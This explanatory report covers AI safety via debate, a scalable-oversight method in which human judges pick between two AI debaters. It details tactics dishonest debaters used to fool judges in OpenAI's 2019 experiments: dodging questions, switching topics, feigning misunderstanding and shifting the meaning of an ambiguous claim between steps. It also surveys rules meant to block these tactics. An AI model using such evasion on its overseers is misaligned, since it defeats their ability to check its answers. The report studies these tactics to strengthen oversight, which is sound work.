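# Can human judges of AI debates detect evasive or shifting arguments?

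## How debate lets a person judge an AI that knows more

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisors cannot answer or check themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a human judge, who knows less about the question than either debater, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018, mainly to train AI systems. The winner of each debate gets the reward, and the hope is that over many debates, telling the truth turns out to be the way to win.

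Debate addresses a weakness in how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, the training produces models that merely sound truthful. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. It also mentions a simulated agent that learned the wrong behaviour in three dimensions because that behaviour looked right in the two-dimensional clip the human evaluator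 saw. The general problem is called scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's win is the other's loss, so an agent that finds a flaw in its opponent's case benefits from pointing it out. If both agents were instead rewarded for seeming honest, they could settle on matching lies. The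 same model can play both sides, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. After training, users need only the model's opening answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels certain, because a judge who stopped at "Bali" would not have thought of the passport, and one who stopped at the passport would not have known about the expedited service.

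By this point the debate has narrowed from a comparison of Bali and Alaska to a question about how long a passport office takes. The judge can decide that without a full description of either destination. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the debate as focusing on "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until one is simple enough to judge directly.

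The narrowing depends on the rule that an agent loses if it switches arguments. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, which Alice had chosen to defend. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They want it anyway because they are interested in agents that already open with their best argument.

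Debate depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. According to Michael and colleagues, the claim requires that the most successful debating strategies leave the judge well informed, and that debaters gain nothing by tricking or confusing the judge or by prolonging the debate indefinitely.

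### Why one line of argument can be enough

The full reasoning behind an answer forms a tree, in which each claim branches into the points that support or attack it, and each of those points branches again. No judge could read the whole tree, but a debate follows only one path from the top to a leaf. The argument that one path can be enough comes from complexity theory, the field of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

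Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. The class P contains the questions such an algorithm can answer alone. NP contains those where it can check a "yes" answer if given the right evidence. For example, it can quickly check a completed timetable for clashes, even if making a timetable without clashes would take a very long time. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that each class is larger than the one before.

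A polynomial-time judge H who sees a single agent's answer and evidence can decide questions in NP. These have the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some evidence x makes H accept the statement q. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a statement x that survives every reply y Bob could make. Each further round adds another alternation between ∃ and ∀. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both sides play optimally, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE.

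The paper's worked example is counting primes, and a small version shows how debate works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, so she claims four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits that half again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the
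second count again. Alice now has to claim that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15 is prime. Bob disputes the last pair, Alice names 15, and the judge divides it by 3 and sees that it isn't prime.

Alice could choose where to hide the error at every split, but she couldn't get rid of it, because the halves have to add up to the whole. The judge only did small sums and one test for primality. The same procedure takes about 100 splits for the roughly 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits.

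The judge's share of the work can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that a judge has to inspect. In one of their constructions, one debater writes out every intermediate value of a calculation, the other names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge inspects at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million gates. The theory's guarantee, set out in the paper's definition of a valid debate, is that the honest side can force the correct outcome against any strategy the dishonest side uses.

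The theory rests on generous assumptions. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies, and they note that the model gives the agents unlimited computing power and assumes judges who are limited but never make mistakes. Evasive arguments test this assumption about judges. Seven years later, Buhl and colleagues still find it unclear whether debate will work when the debaters have realistic limits.

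### Where evasion breaks the argument

For the theory to hold in a real debate, the honest debater must be able to force attention onto the flawed step, and the judge must recognise the flaw when shown it. Barnes and colleagues call the first condition a "key requirement", and add that the verdict must then depend on whether that small piece of the argument is correct. On the second, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge sees it as one. If both conditions hold, a dishonest debater has to avoid any claim that looks false on close inspection, which makes it hard to argue for a wrong answer. A win is also evidence for an answer only if the other debater brought up the relevant criticisms, as Barnes explained in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

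In the prime-counting game, once Bob points to the numbers from 12 to 15, the rules don't let Alice switch to 8 to 11. Debates in ordinary language have no such rule. Suppose that in the vacation debate Bob had answered the passport objection with "Bali has the finest beaches in Asia, and this is the dry season." The objection would remain unanswered, but the latest statement would be about beaches. If Alice went along with the change of subject, the debate would leave the one point the judge could have checked.

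Under the 2018 rule, Bob loses because he switched arguments. The rule is meant to spare the judge effort, but only the judge can apply it, and only after noticing the switch. When people played the debaters at OpenAI in 2019, the dishonest ones often avoided being caught by switching arguments in this way.

A smoother reply can make the evasion harder to recognise. Bob might say, "People fly to Bali at short notice all the time." This sounds like an answer because it is about travel and timing, but it gives the judge no information about this traveller's passport. Even a judge focused on the disputed point could conclude that Bob had addressed it.

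Contradictions are harder to recognize in a long debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still decide any problem in PSPACE, because each step needs only a local check. But a human judge would probably miss a contradiction between a debater's fifth and 80th statements unless the opponent showed the two together.

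The 2018 paper measured how much a liar gains by not committing to a specific claim, using a machine as the judge. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, which the two debaters took turns revealing. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2% to 59.7%. A classifier doesn't follow an argument or notice a dodge, so these figures don't measure how well people detect evasion.

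### Consultancy, and two things to measure

In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, so that every debate contains a falsehood for the judge to detect. This report calls the debater who defends the correct answer honest, and the one who defends a wrong or clearly worse answer dishonest. The judge is a person unless otherwise stated.

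Researchers test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst-case version of RLHF. One expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, with a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The judge must notice any unanswered question alone, since there is no opponent to point it out.

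Comparing debate with a consultant can make debate look more effective than it is. If the consultant must lie half the time, some of debate's lead may come from that requirement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids making the consultant argue for falsehoods, on the ground that doing so weakens the baseline.

Most experiments report verdict accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Detection rate is the share of debates containing a given tactic in which the judge notices it. Either can be high while the other is low.

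Barnes and colleagues used a physics puzzle that asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the air weighs almost nothing and the meltwater fills the volume that the floating ice displaced. In a hypothetical debate on this puzzle, the dishonest debater claims that the level falls as the air escapes. The honest debater asks whether the bubble adds any weight, and the dishonest one replies, "What matters is how much room the bubble takes up." One judge misses the dodge but votes correctly, remembering from school that melting ice leaves the level unchanged. Another notices that the question went unanswered but still finds the picture of escaping air convincing and votes for the wrong answer. The first judge raises verdict accuracy but lowers the detection rate, and the second does the opposite.

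Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ask judges for an answer before and after the debate, which helps to separate the debate's effect from what the judges already believed. This makes verdict accuracy easier to interpret but doesn't measure whether judges detect evasion. Liu and colleagues ask whether the judge noticed bias in either side's arguments only after collecting the verdict, so the question can't make judges more wary before they decide. They tested rhetorical styles such as jargon and extra length rather than dodged questions, but the same order of questions would suit a study of evasion. Such a study would also need debates without evasion, because a judge who reported evasion every time would otherwise have a perfect detection rate.

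## Dodging, changing the subject, contradiction and shifting meaning

Measuring how often judges notice evasion requires a definition of evasion that excludes honest debating. Honest debaters also ask for clarification, bring in new evidence, correct themselves and use words loosely, so a judge who penalized all of this would often penalize the side that is right.

The judge has only the transcript, so the rule has to depend on what one debater asked, what the other replied and what each did next, rather than on motive.

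### Evasion, clarification and fair refusal

Evasion is responding to a question without answering it. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) describe how politicians in interviews avoid a direct answer while seeming responsive, and they invited other teams to build software that detects this. One entry, *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), defines categories of evasion. Dodging means ignoring the question altogether. Deflection starts on topic but shifts to a different point from the one the question asked about. A partial answer gives part of the information and leaves out the rest.

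A speaker can also withhold information openly, by declining to answer, admitting ignorance or asking what the question means. *PolERo* (2026), a study of Romanian politicians, puts these three responses in a separate category, clear non-replies. The distinction is useful for debate because everyone can see that a question is still open after "I don't know", whereas a good deflection makes it look answered.

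People who apply these categories don't always agree. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports on a collection of 3,756 questions and answers from White House interviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between labellers was 0.64 when they only had to say whether a reply was clear, ambivalent or an open non-reply, and 0.48 when they had to choose among nine types. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because a partial answer and an overly general one both leave something out. But the labellers saw each question next to its answer, while a debate judge may have to look back several turns to find the question.

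A fair request for clarification is the honest move most easily mistaken for evasion. In *Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective*, the philosopher van Laar proposes rules for such requests. Anyone who complains that a sentence is ambiguous has the burden of proof, so they must point to a sentence the other side actually used and spell out the different things it could mean. If the complaint fails, they must withdraw it. Van Laar considers a needless complaint a bad move in itself because it diverts the discussion. Debate also needs a rule that the debater answers the question once the other side has clarified it.

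Some questions shouldn't be answered as asked. Suppose the honest debater in the ice-cube debate is asked, "Does the water level fall while the ice melts, or only when the air escapes?" The level never falls, so either answer would concede the debate. The debater has to reject both options and say that the level doesn't fall. *Fallacies of Evading the Facts*, a textbook chapter, lists this kind of question as a "complex question".

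A dishonest debater can refuse to answer in much the same words as an honest one. Barnes and colleagues imagine a debater who, when asked whether some claim is true, replies that the claim "is framed in the wrong way" and isn't really true or false. This reply gives the opponent nothing to attack, whereas an honest debater names the false assumption and denies it, and the opponent can attack that denial. Barnes and colleagues add that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it afterwards.

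Part of the difficulty goes away if the judge doesn't have to decide whether a statement is true. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, use the old puzzle of whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false. They solve it by having the judge decide which of two answers to a question is better, and by letting debaters propose alternative answers to each other's subquestions. An honest debater could then answer that France has no king, and the judge would compare that with the alternative.

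### Topic switches and contradictions

A topic switch raises a new point while an earlier objection is still unanswered. New evidence can look the same because it is also a new point. One way to tell them apart is to suppose the new point is true and ask whether it weakens the objection. In the vacation debate, the objection to Bali is that the traveller has no passport, which is still a problem even if Bali has the finest beaches in Asia. The objection would be much weaker if Bob had said that a nearby office prints passports on the same day.

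Bob may also have good evidence that has nothing to do with passports, such as the price of the flight. He can fairly use it if he first responds to the passport argument, even by conceding it, but he can't bring up the price instead of responding.

This test is harder to apply when a debater says that an objection doesn't matter. An honest debater will sometimes need to tell an opponent who quibbles, "Even if you're right, it wouldn't change the answer." But this reply is also an obvious way to avoid an objection the debater can't answer. A commenter on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues predicted that a debater caught on a point would start to argue that it was irrelevant. The judge needs some grasp of the subject to decide whether it is, but knows less about the subject than either debater.

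A debater contradicts itself when it asserts something incompatible with an earlier statement it hasn't withdrawn. Van Laar makes this exact by giving each speaker a "commitment store", a list of the statements the speaker currently stands by. An assertion adds a statement to the list and a retraction removes one. A contradiction occurs when two statements on the list can't both be true, and an open correction occurs when the debater retracts the old statement before asserting the new one. The debater should also retract anything that rested on the old statement. Otherwise the correction is only partial, and the debater keeps a conclusion that has lost its support.

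Two statements that seem to contradict each other can both be true if they describe different cases. "The level stays the same when the iceberg melts" is true of an iceberg with an air bubble inside, and "the level falls when the iceberg melts" is true of one with a lump of iron inside. A debater who said both might be consistent. A judge who missed the switch between icebergs would see a contradiction, and an opponent could encourage that mistake.

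### Equivocation and ordinary ambiguity

Equivocation is using one phrase in two senses, switching to whichever sense answers the current challenge. Honest speakers also use ambiguous and vague phrases, which the textbook chapter *Clarifying Arguments* treats as separate topics. An ambiguous phrase has two or more meanings, and a speaker can move between them. A vague word such as "rich" has one meaning but no sharp boundary, which causes no problem until a case falls near the boundary.

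Van Laar illustrates this with a Dutch court case. A man who had a suspended licence and had drunk some beer wanted to move his car somewhere safer, so he walked beside it and pushed it towards a parking lot with the engine running. Van Laar imagines him telling a police officer that he can't be convicted because he isn't driving. He isn't driving in the narrow sense of the word, but he is in the wide sense, which is the one the law uses.

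The man may not be trying to deceive anyone, since he may not realise that the officer has a second meaning in mind. Speakers never know exactly how their listeners will take their words, so van Laar concludes that banning ambiguous sentences from discussion would be unreasonable. In his view, though, once the listener has pointed out the ambiguity, the speaker may not use that sentence again until they have settled the matter, and a speaker who keeps using it has left the discussion.

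Barnes and colleagues also reject an outright ban on ambiguity. The judge can't rule that whoever speaks ambiguously loses, because the honest debater will inevitably do so too. Under van Laar's rule, the judge would instead watch how a debater responds to a challenge. An honest debater can choose one meaning and defend the whole argument with it, even if that means losing a point, but an equivocator can't, because the argument depends on both meanings.

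### OpenAI's debates of 2019

OpenAI's experiments in the second half of 2019, which Barnes and colleagues described in 2020, show what dishonest debaters do when they can argue however they like. People who understood the problem stood in for the AI debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics.

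The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in quotations. They chose physics because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judges, a difficulty they thought debate would have to handle. Suitable questions were hard to find. Smart, attentive judges had to get them wrong often, debaters had to get them right reliably, and no single simple argument could be enough to settle them. A question about slinkies was difficult because videos clearly showed what happened, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. Several other questions looked promising until someone tried to build the dishonest case and found it fairly reasonable.

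In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right or wrong answer. But the workers hurried, even when the team screened for smart ones, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour.

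After this, the team dropped the statistical comparison and instead aimed for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage that participants could feel, and a fixed threshold was quicker to check than a difference from a baseline. The team came to believe that free-text debate wouldn't reach this goal.

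Dishonest debaters could often ignore questions, or requests to focus on one part of their argument. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered, so a debater who ignored one took little risk. Debaters could also pretend to misunderstand a question or say that it was too imprecise to answer. In her interview with Filan, Barnes mentions that a debater could also pretend the critic was referring to something else. Many debates never narrowed, and the two sides just repeated slightly different versions of the most compelling part of their case.

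In one exchange about the melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand, to stall and gain control of the debate.

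Under van Laar's rules, the first half of that reply is a nearly ideal request for clarification, because it picks out the opponent's own words and suggests a meaning for them. A judge who read only that half would have little reason to be suspicious. The counter-question is a better sign of evasion, because it asks the honest debater for something new before answering the original question. The evidence would be stronger still if the honest debater clarified the question and the next reply also failed to answer it.

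Some dishonest debaters took control by framing the problem misleadingly, then making claims that were individually true but led, within that framing, to the wrong answer. The honest debater ended up attacking the dishonest debater's account, which the team thought went worse than presenting an account and having the dishonest debater attack it. A judge could look for all four tactics in this section and find none, because the debater might answer every question, stay on the subject, use words consistently and never contradict an earlier statement. Barnes and Christiano list misleading implications as a problem separate from evasiveness and ambiguity.

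The evidence for all of these failures comes from people who ran the debates and sometimes took part in them. The team wrote that things happened "often" or "frequently" but gave no rates. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for her work, which was closer to "fiddling around". The team also knew which debater was dishonest, which makes a dodge much easier to recognise. Their account is good evidence that a determined person can fool attentive judges with these tactics. It doesn't show what share of dodges the judges missed or which tactic fooled them most.

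Filan asked Barnes whether the trouble was just poor comprehension, so that a smart enough reader would have noticed the honest debater pointing at a real flaw. Barnes thought it was more fundamental. She described someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand at all. Each physicist says the other's argument has a flaw, and however closely the listener pays attention, it isn't clear which alleged flaw to pursue. So even a judge who noticed every unanswered objection would still have to know which ones mattered.

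The team turned to stricter formats, including recursion, in which the next round covers only one disputed claim from the previous round. These formats were meant to stop debaters from changing the subject, but they also gave debaters a reason to change what their claims meant.

### One claim with two meanings

Barnes and colleagues reduce the trick to a short argument for a conclusion Y:

1. X is true.
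2. If X is true, then Y is true.

The dishonest debater argues that X is true (step 1) and that X supports Y (step 2), but words X so that it can mean two things. X1 is true but doesn't support Y, while X2 supports Y but is false. The debater claims to have meant X1 when the opponent attacks step 1, and uses X2 when the opponent attacks step 2. Neither meaning makes both steps hold, but the debater never has to defend both at once.

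This agrees closely with van Laar's definition of equivocation. The listener can accept all the reasons on one reading and the step from the reasons to the conclusion on another, but the argument as a whole fails on every reading. Van Laar borrows a phrase from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who says such an argument has either bite or bearing, but not both. Van Laar's definition applies even if nobody has yet challenged the argument. In a debate, the dishonest debater also gets to see how the opponent attacks before choosing a meaning.

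Barnes and colleagues compare the trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend. Here X2 is the bold claim and X1 the modest one, but the debater moves in the opposite direction. An attack on step 2 makes the debater switch from X1 to X2, because only X2 supports Y.

Counting primes shows the trick clearly, and Barnes and colleagues use a similar count in their sample debate. There are four primes from 0 to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose the dishonest debater claims there are five, by counting three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the three, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the two, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct, but the total counts 5 twice.

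| Where the number 5 belongs | "Three primes between 0 and 5" | "Two primes between 5 and 10" | Can the two counts be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both halves | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, 5 would count twice |
| Only in the lower half | True (2, 3, 5) | False (only 7) | Yes |
| Only in the upper half | False (only 2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Yes |

If 5 is in both halves, the debater has X1, where the counts are true but can't be added to get a total. If 5 is in only one half, the debater has X2, where the counts could be added but one of them is wrong. A judge who looks at only one half can't see this. As Barnes explained to Filan, a reader who meets an ambiguous phrase in one context can easily miss that it conflicts with another context they can't see.

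### When asking "which do you mean?" fails

The honest debater can refute the prime count by asking whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the two halves overlap and the total is wrong. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong. The honest debater has to ask this before disputing the count from 5 to 10, because afterwards the dishonest debater knows that the convenient answer is yes.

Other concepts take more than one question to clarify. A phrase that leaves ten yes-or-no details open has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible meanings. If the judge has room to read only six answers, 16 meanings remain, and the dishonest debater can still pick whichever suits the next challenge. In the later OpenAI debates, a whole argument had to fit into 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found that even "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many reasonable readings.

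The honest debater can also wait for the answer and then explain that each meaning makes one step correct but not the other. The judge then has to keep track of both steps and both meanings at once. Barnes and colleagues say this might sometimes work but didn't seem to work reliably in practice, and they expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

The procedure that van Laar recommends imposes a similar burden. Someone who alleges equivocation must list the possible meanings, then defeat every version of the argument that the other side can produce from them. Van Laar gives his speakers an imaginary machine that checks whether the conventions of their language allow a sentence to have a given meaning, but a judge who is new to physics has no such tool.

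Barnes and colleagues also put the problem in mathematical form, using a computation with 2ⁿ steps on a machine whose memory holds more than the judge could read in the whole debate. The dishonest debater gives a starting state A, a halfway state B and a false final state C. If the dishonest debater had to write out B in full, the honest one could challenge the half that contains the mistake, as in the count of primes below 16.

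A short, ambiguous description of B still causes little trouble in the first round. Only one halfway state follows from A, and only one leads to C. These two states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for the value of that bit. Either answer rules out one of the two states, so the debater knows which half to challenge.

After two or more rounds, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be states that the dishonest debater has only described. Exponentially many readings of the middle can then fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many can fit some reading of the end, even though none fits both. The honest debater can't find the flawed half with any number of questions that the judge could handle, which in this model means any polynomial number.

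A commenter on the writeup described a guessing game that works in a similar way. One player thinks of a word and the other asks questions about it. Whenever the guesser gets close, the first player switches to another word that fits all the answers so far. No answer contradicts an earlier one, so a judge who checked only for contradictions would find nothing wrong.

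## Debate rules that limit what the judge must track

A judge of a free-text debate has to remember every objection, notice which ones went unanswered and work out which of those mattered. Debate rules can reduce this work. OpenAI's 2019 team wrote an especially detailed set after dishonest debaters repeatedly evaded questions. In the format Barnes and colleagues describe, the debaters break each argument into short pieces, and the debate then restarts on one piece they disagree about.

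### The recursive format

Each round concerns a claim and an objection to it, with one debater defending each. A round has four steps.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four subclaims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can't exceed 250 characters.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can attack one subclaim or the structure of the argument, for example by pointing out that the subclaims don't add up to the conclusion.
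3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges one accepts that the whole debate may turn on it.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. The judge can look back at earlier rounds to see what the words mean, but the verdict concerns only the last round.

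The third step prevents the easiest form of evasion, which is to answer an objection by changing the subject. Without it, Bob could answer the passport objection in the vacation debate by praising Bali's beaches and hope that nobody noticed. Under these rules, he has to concede the objection or risk losing the debate over it, and if the debate moves to that objection, his next subclaims have to be about passports. The judge therefore doesn't have to notice that an answer is missing. The last permitted round is an exception, because debaters can raise objections in it but can't respond to them.

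Both debaters write at the same time because the team worried that whoever spoke first or last would have an advantage. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had also raised a concern about asymmetries between building a case and attacking one, which are familiar from competitive policy debate. In this format, each debater does both. Debaters can also number a passage and refer back to it by number, which saves characters and lets the judge trust that the reference is accurate.

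The rules don't specify who picks the objection in the fourth step. The team let the dishonest debater choose, so the format would have to work under unfavourable conditions. An honest debater must therefore be ready to defend the claim under attack whenever it challenges an objection, because its opponent can pick the claim that is hardest to explain.

Concessions are also hard to interpret. If a debate ends because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge must assume under the rules that each objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure this assumption is wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and raises an objection that would succeed 15% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it and the debate moves to it, the honest debater's chance of winning drops from 90% to 85%. Conceding is better if it lowers that chance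 by less than five percentage points. After a concession, the judge would treat the objection as probably valid, although it would have failed 85% of the time.

### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues explain the format with a sample debate about the number of primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater correctly objects.

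Four of the primes lie above 10, so a total of nine requires five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four, and the second round takes up this objection. The judge can now forget the numbers from 11 to 20. The honest debater next attacks the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10, saying there is only one. These two claims go to the third round, which ends with no standing objections, so the judge decides between them.

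The answer depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The honest debater has already asked about this in cross-examination, which takes place outside the main debate, and shows the judge the reply, which defined the range as greater than 5 and up to 10. The judge only has to check 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Since 7 is the only prime among them, the dishonest debater loses the round and the whole debate. If the reply had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the structure of the argument instead.

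The judge has settled a question about 20 numbers by checking five. But this is the easiest kind of case for the format, because every subclaim has an exact value and the parts must add up to the total. Barnes and colleagues were already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and mostly wanted to study fuzzier reasoning. An argument about a melting iceberg doesn't divide into halves this way, and the debaters must agree on its parts before they can dispute one.

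### Assuming that one debater is honest

The judge is also instructed to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The full rules contain a slightly stronger assumption, that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims.

A debater loses if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled, however good the rest of its case is. Barnes and colleagues think that looking for evidence of a lie can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments about unfamiliar physics. The judge can also take anything both debaters agree on as true.

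In training, both debaters may well be lying. The argument for the instruction still holds if they are, as long as judges who follow it prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. Suppose two copies of a model debate each other, each free to choose its strategy, and the copies win equally often when both are honest.

If both copies lie, at least one has at most a 50% chance of winning and could raise it above 50% by becoming honest. If only one copy lies, it wins less than half the time and could raise its chance to 50% by becoming honest. The only stable outcome is for both to be honest, because neither then gains by changing. Barnes and colleagues point out that the best strategy therefore doesn't depend on how the judge decides between two liars.

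A judge who preferred honesty only 51% of the time would satisfy the condition, so a judge could be good enough for the theoretical argument and still be wrong in nearly half of the debates. The team's own target for correct verdicts was over 90%. The condition is still demanding, because it covers every dishonest strategy, including evasive ones that nobody has tried yet.

Barnes and colleagues raise an objection themselves. Training changes a model in small steps, so a model that often lies at first has to learn to lie less before it stops. The argument implies that complete honesty will be rewarded, but it doesn't cover a debater who tells one lie against an opponent who tells five. If the judge catches only the single lie, a judge following the instruction would conclude that the opponent is the honest one, and that verdict would push the model in the wrong direction.

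A commenter on the writeup suggested that training would reward partial honesty after all, because a debater who lies more often tends to get caught first. Suppose one debater tells a lie the judge can catch in 20% of its turns, the other does so in 10%, and the debate ends in the first round with such a lie. The more dishonest debater would be the only one caught about 64% of the time and the other about 29%, with both caught in the same round otherwise. This gives debaters a clear incentive to tell fewer lies that the judge can catch, but a debater could benefit equally by lying just as often and hiding it better. Judges would also have to punish a lie even when the debater called the point irrelevant.

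The instruction also creates two problems for a study of evasion. An honest debater who makes a mistake can look like a liar, so a judge who applies the instruction strictly may decide the debate on that mistake. And if one proven lie loses the debate, a dishonest debater has more reason to avoid definite claims, so the debate still needs rules that require debaters to make them.

### Rules in later experiments

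Later experiments have mostly used simpler rules that let the judge read the whole exchange. Michael et al., Carro et al. and Liu et al. all used human judges. The prompt for AI debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) adds rules about evidence and repetition. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer et al. (2026) trained a model to debate solutions to maths problems in front of a weaker AI judge, with one debater (Alice) proposing a solution and the other (Bob) criticising it.

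| Rule | Where it appears | Tactic it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Verified quotations | Michael and colleagues; *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Inventing evidence |
| Simultaneous turns | Michael and colleagues, for opening statements; Carro and colleagues, for every round | Adapting an answer to what the opponent has just written |
| No new evidence in rebuttals | Liu and colleagues | Changing the subject when the opponent has little chance to reply |
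| One line of reasoning | Carro and colleagues | Drifting towards the opponent's position under different wording |
| Word limits | Carro and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | Burying the disputed point in a long reply |
| Verdict on the original answer only | Kenton and colleagues | Replacing an answer after criticism |

Michael and colleagues ran debates about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted quotations in yellow so the judge knew they were word for word. A debater couldn't make up a line of dialogue but could still quote a real one misleadingly, and only the opponent could supply the missing context. With these limits, the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in a round.

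The prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also lists deductions for unverified evidence, for repeating arguments and for citing the same evidence in every round. A penalty for repetition would have been useful in the 2019 debates, where both sides often restated their best point. However, an honest debater needs to repeat a question that the opponent has dodged, and a judge who applies the penalty without noticing the dodge would punish the wrong debater. The prompt also encourages the AI debaters to use persuasive rhetoric and to take advantage of what they know about the judge, so they still have many ways to mislead with verified evidence.

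When debaters write their turns simultaneously, a debater who wants to choose the most convenient meaning of a word in response to the opponent's latest attack must wait until the next round. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, each side wrote three turns and saw only the earlier rounds, so neither could answer an objection first raised in the third round. A judge who counted unanswered objections would have to ignore those.

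Carro and colleagues chose this design partly because earlier work had found that judges favoured the second speaker. In Liu and colleagues' study, however, human judges did better when the correct side spoke first. Michael and colleagues let the debaters take turns after their opening statements but showed the judge each pair of speeches only when both were ready. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

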